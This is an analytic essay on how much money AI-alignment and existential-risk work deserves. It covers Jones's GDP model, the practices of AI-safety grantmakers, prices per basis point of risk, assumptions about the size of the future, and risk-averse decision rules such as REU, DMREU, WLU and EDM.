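The economist Charles Jones has modeled how much a whole country should spend to reduce AI risk, and the optimal amount was 8.1% of GDP on average. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

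The calculation then needs an assumption about what the money achieves. If society spends *n* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

**risk = *δ* × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)ⁿ]**

Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, *δ* is 1% and the other two are 0.5, so spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

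This result is hard to reconcile with the value of life in the same model. After allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older when the risk arrives, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption. Consumption equals GDP in the model, so the plan's 0.33 percentage point reduction in risk is worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years of GDP. The plan costs 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP, which is about four times its benefit.

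The formula seems to count the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If both cover ten years, even the first dollar returns only about 42 cents at the baseline, so the optimal spending is zero. The 8.1% average comes from the same formula, so it is probably much too high as well.

The broader case for spending doesn't depend on the baseline risk. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar returns about $2. The assumed effectiveness of spending matters even more. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so if spending a year's GDP removed 25 basis points of risk, each basis point would cost about $1.2 trillion, over a thousand times the top of Zhang's range.

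A basis point of risk reduction is worth about $340 billion to some 340 million Americans, at $10 million per life. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. At the model's baseline effectiveness, that money removes about 0.1 basis points, worth roughly $40 billion, but it would have to remove about 0.3 to pay for itself. At $1 billion per basis point, removing 0.3 would cost $300 million. So if alignment funders are even roughly right about their prices, the country should spend far more than it does, although nobody knows how quickly the price would rise as spending approached $100 billion.

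A donor can't use Jones's conclusion as a threshold for grants. Jones asks how much ordinary consumption Americans should give up to be safer, but a donor has already decided to give the money away and is choosing where it does the most good. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) presented Jones's result on the Effective Altruism Forum ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). A commenter objected that health charities save lives for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in the model. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was addressing policymakers, who use standard values and count American lives.

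Leaving out future generations makes sense for that audience. Shulman and Thornley point out that giving them full weight would justify reducing risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government can't adopt as policy. Counting only Americans raises a different problem. People who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves and those around them. Voters may be less willing to pay to prevent an AI catastrophe, because doing so protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

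### How large funders decide now

In 2026 the largest funders describe their alignment grantmaking without mentioning a price per basis point. Coefficient Giving refers to grants "clearly above our bar" but doesn't state the bar as a number. It expects to keep rejecting many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. This is how a funder reasons when it compares grants with each other rather than with the value of saving the world.

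Coefficient Giving is also making decisions faster. A typical grant needs approval from one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. In that time, an investigator could roughly estimate how much risk the grant would remove, but would struggle to do so carefully.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, describes Longview Philanthropy as mainly an adviser to major philanthropists. Longview directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026, mostly through recommendations that donors can accept or reject.

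The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025. In its "S-process", several evaluators judge how the value of a grant to each applicant changes as the amount grows, and the fund uses their judgments to divide the money. The evaluators quantify diminishing returns, but only in relative terms, and they don't have to estimate a change in existential risk.

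The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 and gives away roughly $3 million a year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. NunoSempere reports that the fund spends about an hour on each grant. At $100 million per basis point, a $50,000 grant only has to reduce existential risk by 0.05 microdooms, or one in twenty million. An hour isn't enough to tell whether a project meets that standard, and a month probably wouldn't be either.

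The prices are easier to judge against a whole budget. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, that year's grants would have to remove 1 to 10 basis points of risk to fall within Zhang's range, 37 to meet the $27 million benchmark, and 185, or almost two percentage points, to meet the ambitious target of $5.4 million. A grantmaker who finds 185 basis points a year absurd can conclude that the ambitious target is out of reach at this scale without estimating the effect of any one grant. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution would have to remove 0.16 to 1.6 basis points to fall within Zhang's range.

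Pricing risk reduction in dollars also assumes that money is the funder's main constraint. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its impact, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the organization closed a call for proposals partly so that staff could look for people to fill gaps in the field. A former employee estimated in March 2026 that only about 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time.

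Suppose a grantmaker has time to investigate only one of two projects. One costs $1 million and reduces risk at $20 million per basis point. The other costs $160 million and reduces risk at $200 million per basis point. The small project is ten times cheaper per basis point but removes only 0.05 basis points, while the large one removes 0.8. If the money would otherwise sit unspent, the grantmaker should investigate the large project, even though every threshold based on cost per basis point favours the small one.

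## How much of the answer comes from the assumed size of the future?

A funder choosing between two alignment projects can rank them without knowing how large the future is. Let *V* be the number of years of life that people will live if humanity survives. A project that costs *C* and lowers extinction risk by *Δ* saves *Δ* × *V* ÷ *C* expected years of life per dollar. To compare two projects, you divide one result by the other, and *V* cancels:

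**(*Δ*₁ × *V* ÷ *C*₁) ÷ (*Δ*₂ × *V* ÷ *C*₂) = (*Δ*₁ ÷ *C*₁) ÷ (*Δ*₂ ÷ *C*₂)**

A project that removes risk at $100 million per basis point is three times as cost-effective as one that removes it at $300 million, whether *V* is a trillion years or a trillion trillion.

Malaria nets avert a fixed number of DALYs per dollar, *h*, regardless of *V*. The ratio of alignment's cost-effectiveness to that of nets is therefore *Δ* × *V* ÷ (*C* × *h*), which doubles when *V* doubles. Proposed prices for a basis point span about four orders of magnitude, while estimates of *V* can span more than fifty.

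### When the future doesn't cancel

The cancelling works only if both projects protect the same future. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that alignment research might make humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years and also improve life for those alive by then. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Project A raises that chance by 10 basis points, which adds 0.001 × *V*. Project B leaves the chance unchanged but makes the surviving future 1% better, which adds 0.8 × 0.01 × *V*, or 0.008 × *V*. B therefore adds eight times as much value as A. The size of *V* still doesn't matter here, but we can't rank the two projects by cost per basis point. If B's improvement fades after a century, the size of *V* does matter, because a longer future increases the value of A but not B.

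Michael Dickens's "alignment to animals" is the same kind of project as B, since it changes what the future contains rather than whether there is one. Tarsney expects that one of a project's effects will usually outweigh the others by orders of magnitude, so a modeller can ignore the rest, but the modeller still has to work out which effect is the largest.

Projects can also differ in how long they reduce risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, models a world that faces the same existential risk in every century. Cutting one century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century of human life. Cutting it by 10% in every century is worth about half a century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 111 centuries if it is 0.1%. The permanent cut is therefore worth about six times as much as the one-century cut at the higher risk, and about 1,100 times as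 much at the lower risk.

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán doubted that such cases are common and suggested that few projects lower risk for more than 50 years. A commenter proposed benign AI as an exception. Muñoz Morán agreed that benign AI might reduce risk for a very long time, but thought that any given project was unlikely to bring it much closer.

### Expansion, extinction and the thousand-year cutoff

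In Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, the long-run value of existential risk work depends mostly on the date of extinction and the speed of expansion into space, and little on the value of each life.

If people expand into space at speed *s* until extinction at time *T*, the space they occupy grows with the cube of the distance travelled, and the total number of years lived is proportional to *s*³ × *T*⁴. Doubling the value of each life doubles the total value, doubling the speed multiplies it by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16.

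The plausible ranges are also very wide. Tarsney assumes that space settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and mentions the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, 0.000057 of the speed of light, as a possible cautious alternative. The first speed is about 1,750 times the second, so the volume settled by any given date is more than 5 billion times as large. Rethink Priorities found that allowing for fast expansion gives existential risk work an extremely high expected value, almost however unlikely that expansion is.

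The model's default cutoff of 3023 avoids this. At today's population, the cutoff leaves about 8 trillion years of life, or roughly 100 billion lives. One commenter objected that surviving the present dangers would secure the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy human lives, nearly all of them from sources other than biological humans. Rethink Priorities planned to use the model to choose its own research projects, and the commenter feared that the model would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

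Derek Shiller agreed that the model underestimates the far future, but said that users could correct much of this. They can choose a later cutoff, set the expansion close to the speed of light, and put a quintillion minds around each star. But they can't change the pattern of population growth, and the model breaks down in the very distant future because it doesn't include the end of the universe. Shiller guessed that the expected value of reaching the far future is infinite, if it is defined at all.

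Another commenter pointed out that, at today's rate of about 10¹⁰ lives per century, 10⁷⁰ lives would take 10⁶⁰ centuries, and the risk of extinction per century would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁰. People seldom question a probability that small when it is only implied by a large number of lives. The first commenter replied that the population would be far larger than today's, and that the risk would probably fall to almost nothing.

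The first commenter also conceded that the true ratio between causes is nothing like 10²⁰, because health and animal charities have long-term effects too, which the model leaves out. Suppose $1 billion spent on alignment removes 1 basis point of risk, and the same money spent on nets removes 0.001 basis points through some side effect on economic growth or politics. *V* multiplies both reductions, so alignment is at most 1,000 times as good, however large the future is. Nobody knows how large that side effect is, or whether it lowers or raises risk.

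### Counting only the next few generations

Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities avoids the argument by counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. It assumes that their number and quality of life are about the same as today or slightly higher. The two limits are roughly when Duffy, then in her early twenties, expected any grandchildren and any great-great-grandchildren, respectively, to die.

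Eight billion people living for 150 years make 1.2 trillion years of life, so removing one basis point of risk is worth 120 million years. In Duffy's model, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets, averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000, or 19.1 million per $1 billion. A project matches AMF if it removes about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion, and is ten times as cost-effective if it removes about 1.6. Duffy sets the threshold at 1.5, or $667 million per basis point. Duffy treats causes within a factor of ten of each other as competitive because the estimates are too rough to separate them.

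The table shows how most of Duffy's twelve scenarios compare with the other causes:

| Project | Basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 10 (implausible) | 72 | 8,525 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher weight for hens | – | 1,132 |
| Scenario 7 (possible) | 7.2 | 844 |
| Scenario 6 (possible) | 3.2 | 374 |
| Scenario 5 (plausible) | 1.5 | 200 |
| Scenario 4 (plausible) | 1.6 | 188 |
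| Scenario 3 (plausible) | 0.8 | 88 |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower weight for hens | – | 73 |
| Scenario 2 (extremely plausible) | 0.3 | 47 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | – | 19.1 |
| Scenario 1 (extremely plausible) | 0.15 | 13 |

The projects that Duffy calls plausible are about 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as the nets, and the two most conservative ones are about as cost-effective as the nets. Random variation in the simulation probably explains some of the smaller gaps. Scenario 4 removes slightly more risk than scenario 5 but scores lower, and scenario 1 should score about 18.

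The comparison with cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, depends on how much a hen can feel. Duffy's higher weight, based on Rethink Priorities' own research, gives a sentient hen an average of 29% of a human's capacity for welfare, while the lower weight gives it 1% to 4%. The campaigns score 15 times higher with the higher weight. To match them, an existential risk project must reduce risk by one basis point for about $106 million with the higher weight, or about $1.6 billion with the lower one. Linch Zhang's range of acceptable prices, $100 million to $1 billion, falls almost entirely between the two. A funder who pays those prices and counts only the next few generations therefore has to decide how much weight to give hens before choosing between the causes.

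The scores assume that returns stay constant as spending grows. Duffy expects returns to change at different rates in different causes, which could alter the ranking for a large donor.

### If the danger continues

Looking further ahead adds value only if people survive to live in the later centuries. Suppose humanity gets through this century and then faces a risk *r* in each later one. Counting this century, the expected length of the future is

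**1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1 ÷ *r* centuries**

The expected future is five centuries long if extinction risk is 20% per century, and 1,000 centuries long if it is 0.1%. Preventing extinction today gains that entire future, so reducing today's risk by one basis point is worth 200 times as much in the second case.

Thorstad concludes that if existential risk recurs every century, a higher estimate of the risk does not make the same research more valuable, which is awkward for people who think the risk is high. A modeller who puts the risk from AI at 25% instead of 0.75% credits the research with reducing risk by 33 times as many basis points, but must also expect humanity's future to be 33 times shorter, and the two effects cancel. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% for one century is then worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%.

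Pessimists can escape this with the time-of-perils hypothesis. As Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) defines it, existential risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
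|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives the value of 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

The value falls from left to right because saving the world this century doesn't help if the world ends in the next. If ten centuries each carry a 20% risk, humanity has a 13% chance of surviving the nine after this one. The hypothesis therefore needs both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards.

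Thorstad doubts that both will happen. Pessimists usually blame today's risk on powerful new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. Spreading to other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes.

Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis is probably an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that technology, rather than consumption, drives the risks from AI and engineered diseases, and that countries tend to leave global safety to one another.

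### Could aligned AI end the danger?

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for alignment research, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, addresses it. Asteroids and nuclear weapons are recurring threats, but humanity would face the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. If humanity survives it, or if such AI turns out to be impossible, that risk ends. A benign superintelligence might then remove the other risks as well.

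This argument applies better to alignment than to most other work on existential risk, because a world saved by alignment research has an aligned superintelligence, while a world that survives a pandemic may still have the AI transition ahead. If that transition carries a 20% risk and everything afterwards is safe, removing a basis point of pandemic risk is worth a fifth less than removing a basis point of AI risk. The argument assumes that whoever controls the superintelligence uses it to protect people.

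*Causes and uncertainty*, the introduction to Rethink Priorities' 2023 series of reports, calls the time-of-perils hypothesis a chain of many uncertain premises. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series, notes that the report on this hypothesis lists at least 18 premises that the hypothesis may need. If all 18 are necessary and independent, and each is 90% likely, the hypothesis has a 15% chance of being true. At 80% each, the chance is 1.8%. These figures are too low if some premises support each other or if there are other routes to safety.

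Estimated risk could also fall over time even if the world becomes no safer. A commenter on Muñoz Morán's report objected to its default later risk of 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, which all but rules out a long-lived advanced civilisation. But if you don't know the true rate, each century of survival is evidence that it is low.

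The commenter's simplest version starts by treating every constant risk per century between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The chance of surviving at least *n* centuries is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The expected length of the future is the sum of these chances, which is infinite if the sum never ends but only about 15 centuries if it covers the 500 million years for which Earth may stay habitable. An infinite expected future can therefore make little difference to a model with a constant population and a realistic end date.

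The estimated value of reducing risk depends heavily on how the value of each future year is assumed to grow. Muñoz Morán combined four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth. With the duration of a project's effect held fixed, the value of the same small cut in risk varied by about eight orders of magnitude across the 20 combinations. In the time of perils scenario, it was 11 million times higher if the value of each year grew with the cube of time, as in steady expansion through space, than if it stayed constant. Adding a second dangerous period later lowered the value by only about a quarter.

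### What the future changes in a comparison

The next table shows the highest cost per basis point at which existential risk work still matches the other two causes. It uses Duffy's scores for the nets and for cage-free campaigns, taking the higher weight for hens, and assumes the population stays near its present size. In the rows with a later risk, the present danger ends at the end of this century.

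| Future counted | Years of life per basis point | Price that matches malaria nets | Price that matches cage-free campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 150 years | 120 million | $6.3 billion | $106 million |
| 20% risk in every later century | 415 million | $22 billion | $370 million |
| 1,000 years, with no other risk | 830 million | $43 billion | $730 million |
| 1% risk in every later century | 8.3 billion | $430 billion | $7.3 billion |
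| 0.1% risk in every later century | 83 billion | $4.3 trillion | $73 billion |

An alignment project that costs $300 million per basis point is more cost-effective than malaria nets in every row, and so is one at NunoSempere's ceiling of $3 billion. For a funder who trusts those prices, the size of the future affects only how far alignment is ahead of nets. It can, however, change whether alignment is ahead of cage-free campaigns. The $300 million project is behind the campaigns if only the next 150 years count and ahead in the other rows, while a project at $1 billion is ahead only if the future is longer than a thousand years.

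Tarsney seems to reach a much less favourable result. Tarsney compares $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with $1 million spent on global health, and counts only benefits after the next thousand years. If humanity settles space, the existential risk project is the better use of the money as long as the long-run risk stays below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold is about 0.0000012% a year. The long-run risk is the most important input in the model, and it includes the chance that another civilisation would have replaced ours anyway, since saving humanity then adds less. With space settlement, a tenfold fall in this risk can raise the project's value 10,000-fold, for the same reason that the time until extinction enters the cross-cause model to the fourth power.

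The thresholds are strict mainly because Tarsney deliberately assumes that the money achieves almost nothing. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. That equals $5,000 trillion per basis point, or 5 million times the top of Zhang's range.

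At $1 billion per basis point, the project would come out ahead even if humanity stayed on Earth, as long as the long-run risk were below about 6% a year. That figure assumes that the basis point counts in full towards surviving the first thousand years, which is too generous if the danger continues. But it shows that the difference between Tarsney's result and the funders' prices comes much more from assumptions about what money can achieve than from assumptions about the future.

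The expected size of the future also depends heavily on its most optimistic version. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 2% chance that it falls to one in a million after this century, a long-run figure that a commenter on Muñoz Morán's report attributes to Carl Shulman. The expected length of the future is

0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000,000 ≈ 20,005 centuries

The 98% scenario contributes five of those centuries. Changing the 2% to 1% halves the value of every basis point, while doubling the risk in the 98% scenario makes almost no difference. Thorstad therefore has to show that the time of perils hypothesis is extremely improbable, not just probably false.

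If the assumed future includes expansion into space, far smaller probabilities can dominate the result in the same way. Rethink Priorities warns that choosing existential risk work on this basis may amount to fanaticism, which means letting a very small chance of an enormous benefit determine the decision. A funder may be willing to act on a 2% chance but not on a one-in-a-billion chance, yet maximising expected value sets no minimum probability.

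## Does alignment research still look good to a risk-averse funder?

Alignment research is a test case for maximising expected value because most projects will probably achieve nothing. The chance of no effect is 80% in Duffy's most conservative scenarios and about 97% in the alignment templates of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model.

Another 2023 report by Laura Duffy, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, starts with a simpler choice between saving 10 people with 99% certainty and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble saves 12 people in expectation and the safe option 9.9, so someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble. They should value a one-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people equally, since it also saves 12 in expectation. Many people would refuse at least one of these gambles, and Duffy works out how the ranking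 of causes changes for them.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

Some people want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction or mass suffering. Others have difference-making risk aversion, which means they especially dislike the risk that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm. Ambiguity aversion is caution about acting when the probabilities are unknown. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix.

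These attitudes can conflict within one person, since fear of extinction is a reason to fund alignment research and fear of wasting the money is a reason not to.

### How the decision rules work

The best-known rule for people who want to avoid the worst is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An example comes from Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* An action has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 2, a 40% chance of one worth 3 and a 40% chance of one worth 6. Its expected value is 4, which you can calculate by starting from the worst outcome and working up. You are certain to get at least 2, you have an 80% chance of getting at least 1 more, and you have a 40% chance of getting another 3 on top:

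2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4

A cautious person gives the uncertain gains less weight than their probabilities. If they square each probability, the value falls to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. In general,

**REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …**

Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the outcomes from worst to best, and *P*₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as *u*₂. The function *r* represents how cautious the person is, and could be squaring, for example.

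Duffy and her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck adapted the rule for people who want to make a difference. Their version (DMREU) ranks the changes a grant causes, not the resulting states of the world. To set the level of caution, you can ask how high the chance of saving 1,000 people must be for a funder to prefer it to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral funder needs just over 1%. If a funder needs 3%, and *r* raises probabilities to a power, that power is about 1.3.

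The $100 million project from the general formula has an 11% chance of removing 5 bp of risk and a 9% chance of adding 2.5 bp. It therefore has a 55-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a 22.5-in-a-million chance of causing it. With the power of 1.3, the weight on preventing extinction drops to 2.5 in a million and the weight on causing it rises to about 30, so the project now looks harmful. Assuming a longer future doesn't change this, because the gain and the loss grow together.

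If the project couldn't backfire, its score would never fall below zero, but its likely failure would still lower the score. The weighted cost per life saved would rise from about $220 to $4,700, close to that of the best health charities.

Under weighted linear utility (WLU), which Rethink Priorities uses again in its 2026 model, an outcome's weight depends on its size instead of its rank. Large gains count for less than their full value, and large losses count for more. Suppose a project has an 11% chance of saving 100 people and a 9% chance of killing 50, an expected gain of 6.5 lives. With weights of 0.6 for the gain, 1.3 for the loss and 1 for no effect, the weighted average is about 0.8 lives.

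DMREU and WLU, as Duffy applies them, give no credit for lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. Duffy accepts that this may be too strict. The expected difference made (EDM) rule counts any change in the probability of a catastrophe, but gives extra weight to the worst estimates of that change. Without that extra weight, the $100 million project lowers the risk by 0.325 bp on average. A mildly cautious funder might weight success as if its chance were 9% and backfire as if its chance were 12%, which cuts the reduction to 0.15 bp. For a more cautious funder who uses weights of 5.5% and 18%, the project adds 0.175 bp of risk.

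### Which projects survive

The next table shows some scores per $1,000 from Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities on the next few generations. The percentages are the chance of an effect and the chance that the effect is good. Duffy gives the scores as powers of ten, so most of the converted scores in the table are approximate.

| Project | Expected value | DMREU, low aversion | WLU, low aversion | EDM, lower aversion | EDM, higher aversion | REU, moderate aversion |
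|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 (20%, 55%) | 13 | −8 | −8 | 4 | −13 | 3 |
| Scenario 9 (20%, 55%) | 806 | −500 | −500 | 200 | −400 | 130 |
| Scenario 3 (90%, 55%) | 88 | −16 | −6 | 63 | 25 | 13 |
| Scenario 4 (90%, 90%) | 188 | 2 | 32 | 160 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 7 (90%, 90%) | 844 | −16 | 100 | 790 | 630 | 130 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher weight for hens | 1,132 | 790 | 630 | 790 | 630 | 1,300 |

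Every existential risk project with a 45% chance that its effect is harmful scores below zero under DMREU and WLU, even if the funder is only slightly risk-averse. Doing nothing scores zero, so a funder with these attitudes should keep the money. Scenario 9 falls furthest because it does so much harm when it backfires.

Duffy concludes that projects with a 90% chance of having a positive effect still look good under small to moderate risk aversion. The WLU scores support this, but the DMREU scores support it less clearly. Under DMREU, scenario 4 scores barely above zero, and scenario 7 scores below zero despite having the same odds and larger effects. At this level of risk aversion, the weighted gains and losses nearly cancel, so a few simulated catastrophes could probably change the sign of a score.

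The risk report also tests a riskier and a more conservative kind of project, with benefits lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years. Under DMREU, a funder who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 would reject all of them. This level of risk aversion is not extreme, since it means wanting 30 expected lives in exchange for 10 certain ones.

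EDM gives more favorable results. The projects that are both unlikely to have an effect and likely to backfire still have positive value under lower ambiguity aversion, but usually have negative value under higher ambiguity aversion. Projects with only one of those weaknesses have positive value at both levels, though they are never more than ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets.

A funder therefore has to decide what counts as making a difference. EDM seems the better choice for alignment research, because a funder who insists on having actually prevented extinction could never find out whether a particular grant had done so.

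In her 2024 talk, Clatterbuck guessed how some kinds of AI work would do under all three kinds of risk aversion. She rated governance and evaluations as fairly safe, a pause as riskier because malicious developers might get ahead, and building more capable agents as bad. She also expects ambiguity-averse funders to pay for research that narrows the probabilities.

### When caution favours preventing extinction

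Aversion to the worst outcomes can make risk reduction more valuable. Suppose the world is worth 100 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of extinction is 20%. A funder who squares the probability of survival values this world at 0.8² × 100 = 64. Lowering the risk to 19% raises that value by about 1.6, while adding 1 to the world's value in every outcome raises it by only 1, even though both improvements have the same expected value. If extinction were 80% likely, the same reduction in risk would add only about 0.4, so this kind of caution does not always favour reducing the risk.

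Duffy reports that moderate aversion to the worst outcomes makes existential risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes, but in the table Scenario 4 falls from about ten times as cost-effective as nets to about the same. The REU scores come from a separate model that also includes the possible mass suffering of hens and shrimp, so its other assumptions, rather than risk aversion, may explain some of the fall.

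Clatterbuck also warns that a person who fears the worst outcome should be especially wary of a project that could make it more likely. The worst outcome may not be extinction, Clatterbuck adds, since people could survive for a very long time in misery, for example under an AI dictatorship.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used that second possibility to argue against preventing extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a wonderful long future, a one-in-a-million chance of an equally terrible one, and otherwise a future with a value close to zero. The wonderful future counts 100 times as much as the terrible one in expected value, but for a funder who squares probabilities, the terrible future counts about 200 times as much as the wonderful one, so making survival more likely makes things worse.

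The answer depends on how cautious the funder is and how unlikely a wonderful future is. With the milder power of 1.3, the wonderful future still counts about four times as much. If survival leads to a wonderful future 99% of the time and a terrible one 1% of the time, even the funder who squares probabilities clearly prefers survival.

Pettigrew also argued that the conclusion might apply to people who aren't cautious themselves. Buchak holds that when you choose for others and don't know their attitude to risk, you should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Future people's attitudes are unknown, so by this rule any decision that mainly affects them should be very cautious. Pettigrew took the disturbing result as a reason to doubt setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a decision rule.

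Mogensen (2022) replies in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and you can flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. If both square the probability of the better outcome, each values the flip at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But Pettigrew's method applies their caution to the total, which is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so it recommends the flip. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes to risk can't justify a method that overrides what they both want.

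Valuing the gamble separately for each person would respect their wishes, but it would mean choosing an outcome that is certain to have less total welfare, which someone who cares only about outcomes can't accept. This method also fails when a decision affects who will exist, because someone who might never exist has no welfare level in the futures without them.

Mogensen's reply counters the argument that a funder should be cautious because other people are, but it doesn't apply to a funder who is very cautious themselves. That funder still has a reason to doubt the rule, since very few cautious people would end the world to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible future.

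### Is wanting to make a difference a good motive?

Difference-making risk aversion faces a separate objection from Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*. They argue that a purely benevolent person wants the world to go well and doesn't mind whose action improves it. Their case rests on examples like this bet on a fair coin, where the numbers are the total value of the world:

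| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a coin flip determines whether the world starts at 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends at 10 or 21. B is better for the world because it has the same chance of ending at 21 as A has of ending at 20, and the other outcome is 10 under both. But a funder who squares probabilities and counts only their own contribution values A at 10 and B at 5.25, and chooses A.

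An alignment grant that prevents extinction resembles option B because it helps only where the world would otherwise have gone badly. A funder who looks only at the grant's own contribution misses that advantage.

Greaves and colleagues also show that risk-averse funders can do less good as a group than if they had all taken risks. Suppose two funders can each choose a safe grant that saves the equivalent of 1.9 lives or a risky one that saves either 4 or none. The risky grants rest on opposite assumptions, so exactly one will succeed. Each funder prefers the safe grant, so together they save 3.8. If both had chosen the risky grants, they would certainly have saved 4.

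Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with these preferences partly want to make their own lives more meaningful. They don't call the preferences immoral, and their objection doesn't apply to someone who maximises the expected difference they make.

In a 2024 post, Clatterbuck offers a qualified defence of focusing on what an action will change. People usually know far more about that than about the total value of the world, so focusing on it could be a practical way to do good. She thinks choosing malaria nets over existential risk work is probably not a mistake of the kind in the coin example.

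Clatterbuck also doubts that difference-making risk aversion is only about oneself. Many people would object if another donor moved millions from malnourished children to insects that have a 1% chance of being sentient. They would also call it a tragic waste if humanity spent all its resources preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen. That seems right, but the concern is about what humanity achieves as a whole, which leaves more room for risky individual grants. By the time of her talk, Clatterbuck had herself become less inclined towards this kind of risk aversion.

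### Many funders, many bets

The likely failure of one grant matters less to a funder who cares about what everyone achieves together. Duffy's models don't test this because they compare individual causes rather than portfolios.

Wilkinson discusses a similar argument in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* A donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Over enough independent donations, the average number cured per gamble will almost certainly be close to 1.01, so even a cautious donor should gamble every time.

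A donor who squares probabilities would need more than 300,000 of the gambles before preferring them to the safe option. Wilkinson reports that 11 would be enough, but this appears to be a mistake, because 11 gambles score about 1.1 on that rule, against 11 for the safe option. If success cured 1,000 people instead of 101, about a dozen gambles would be enough.

Wilkinson concludes that the argument does not rule out risk aversion. It applies only if the donor treats each choice as part of a long plan, and it has exceptions, including very high stakes and decisions near the end of the series. Both exceptions could apply to alignment research, especially if advanced AI arrives within a few years.

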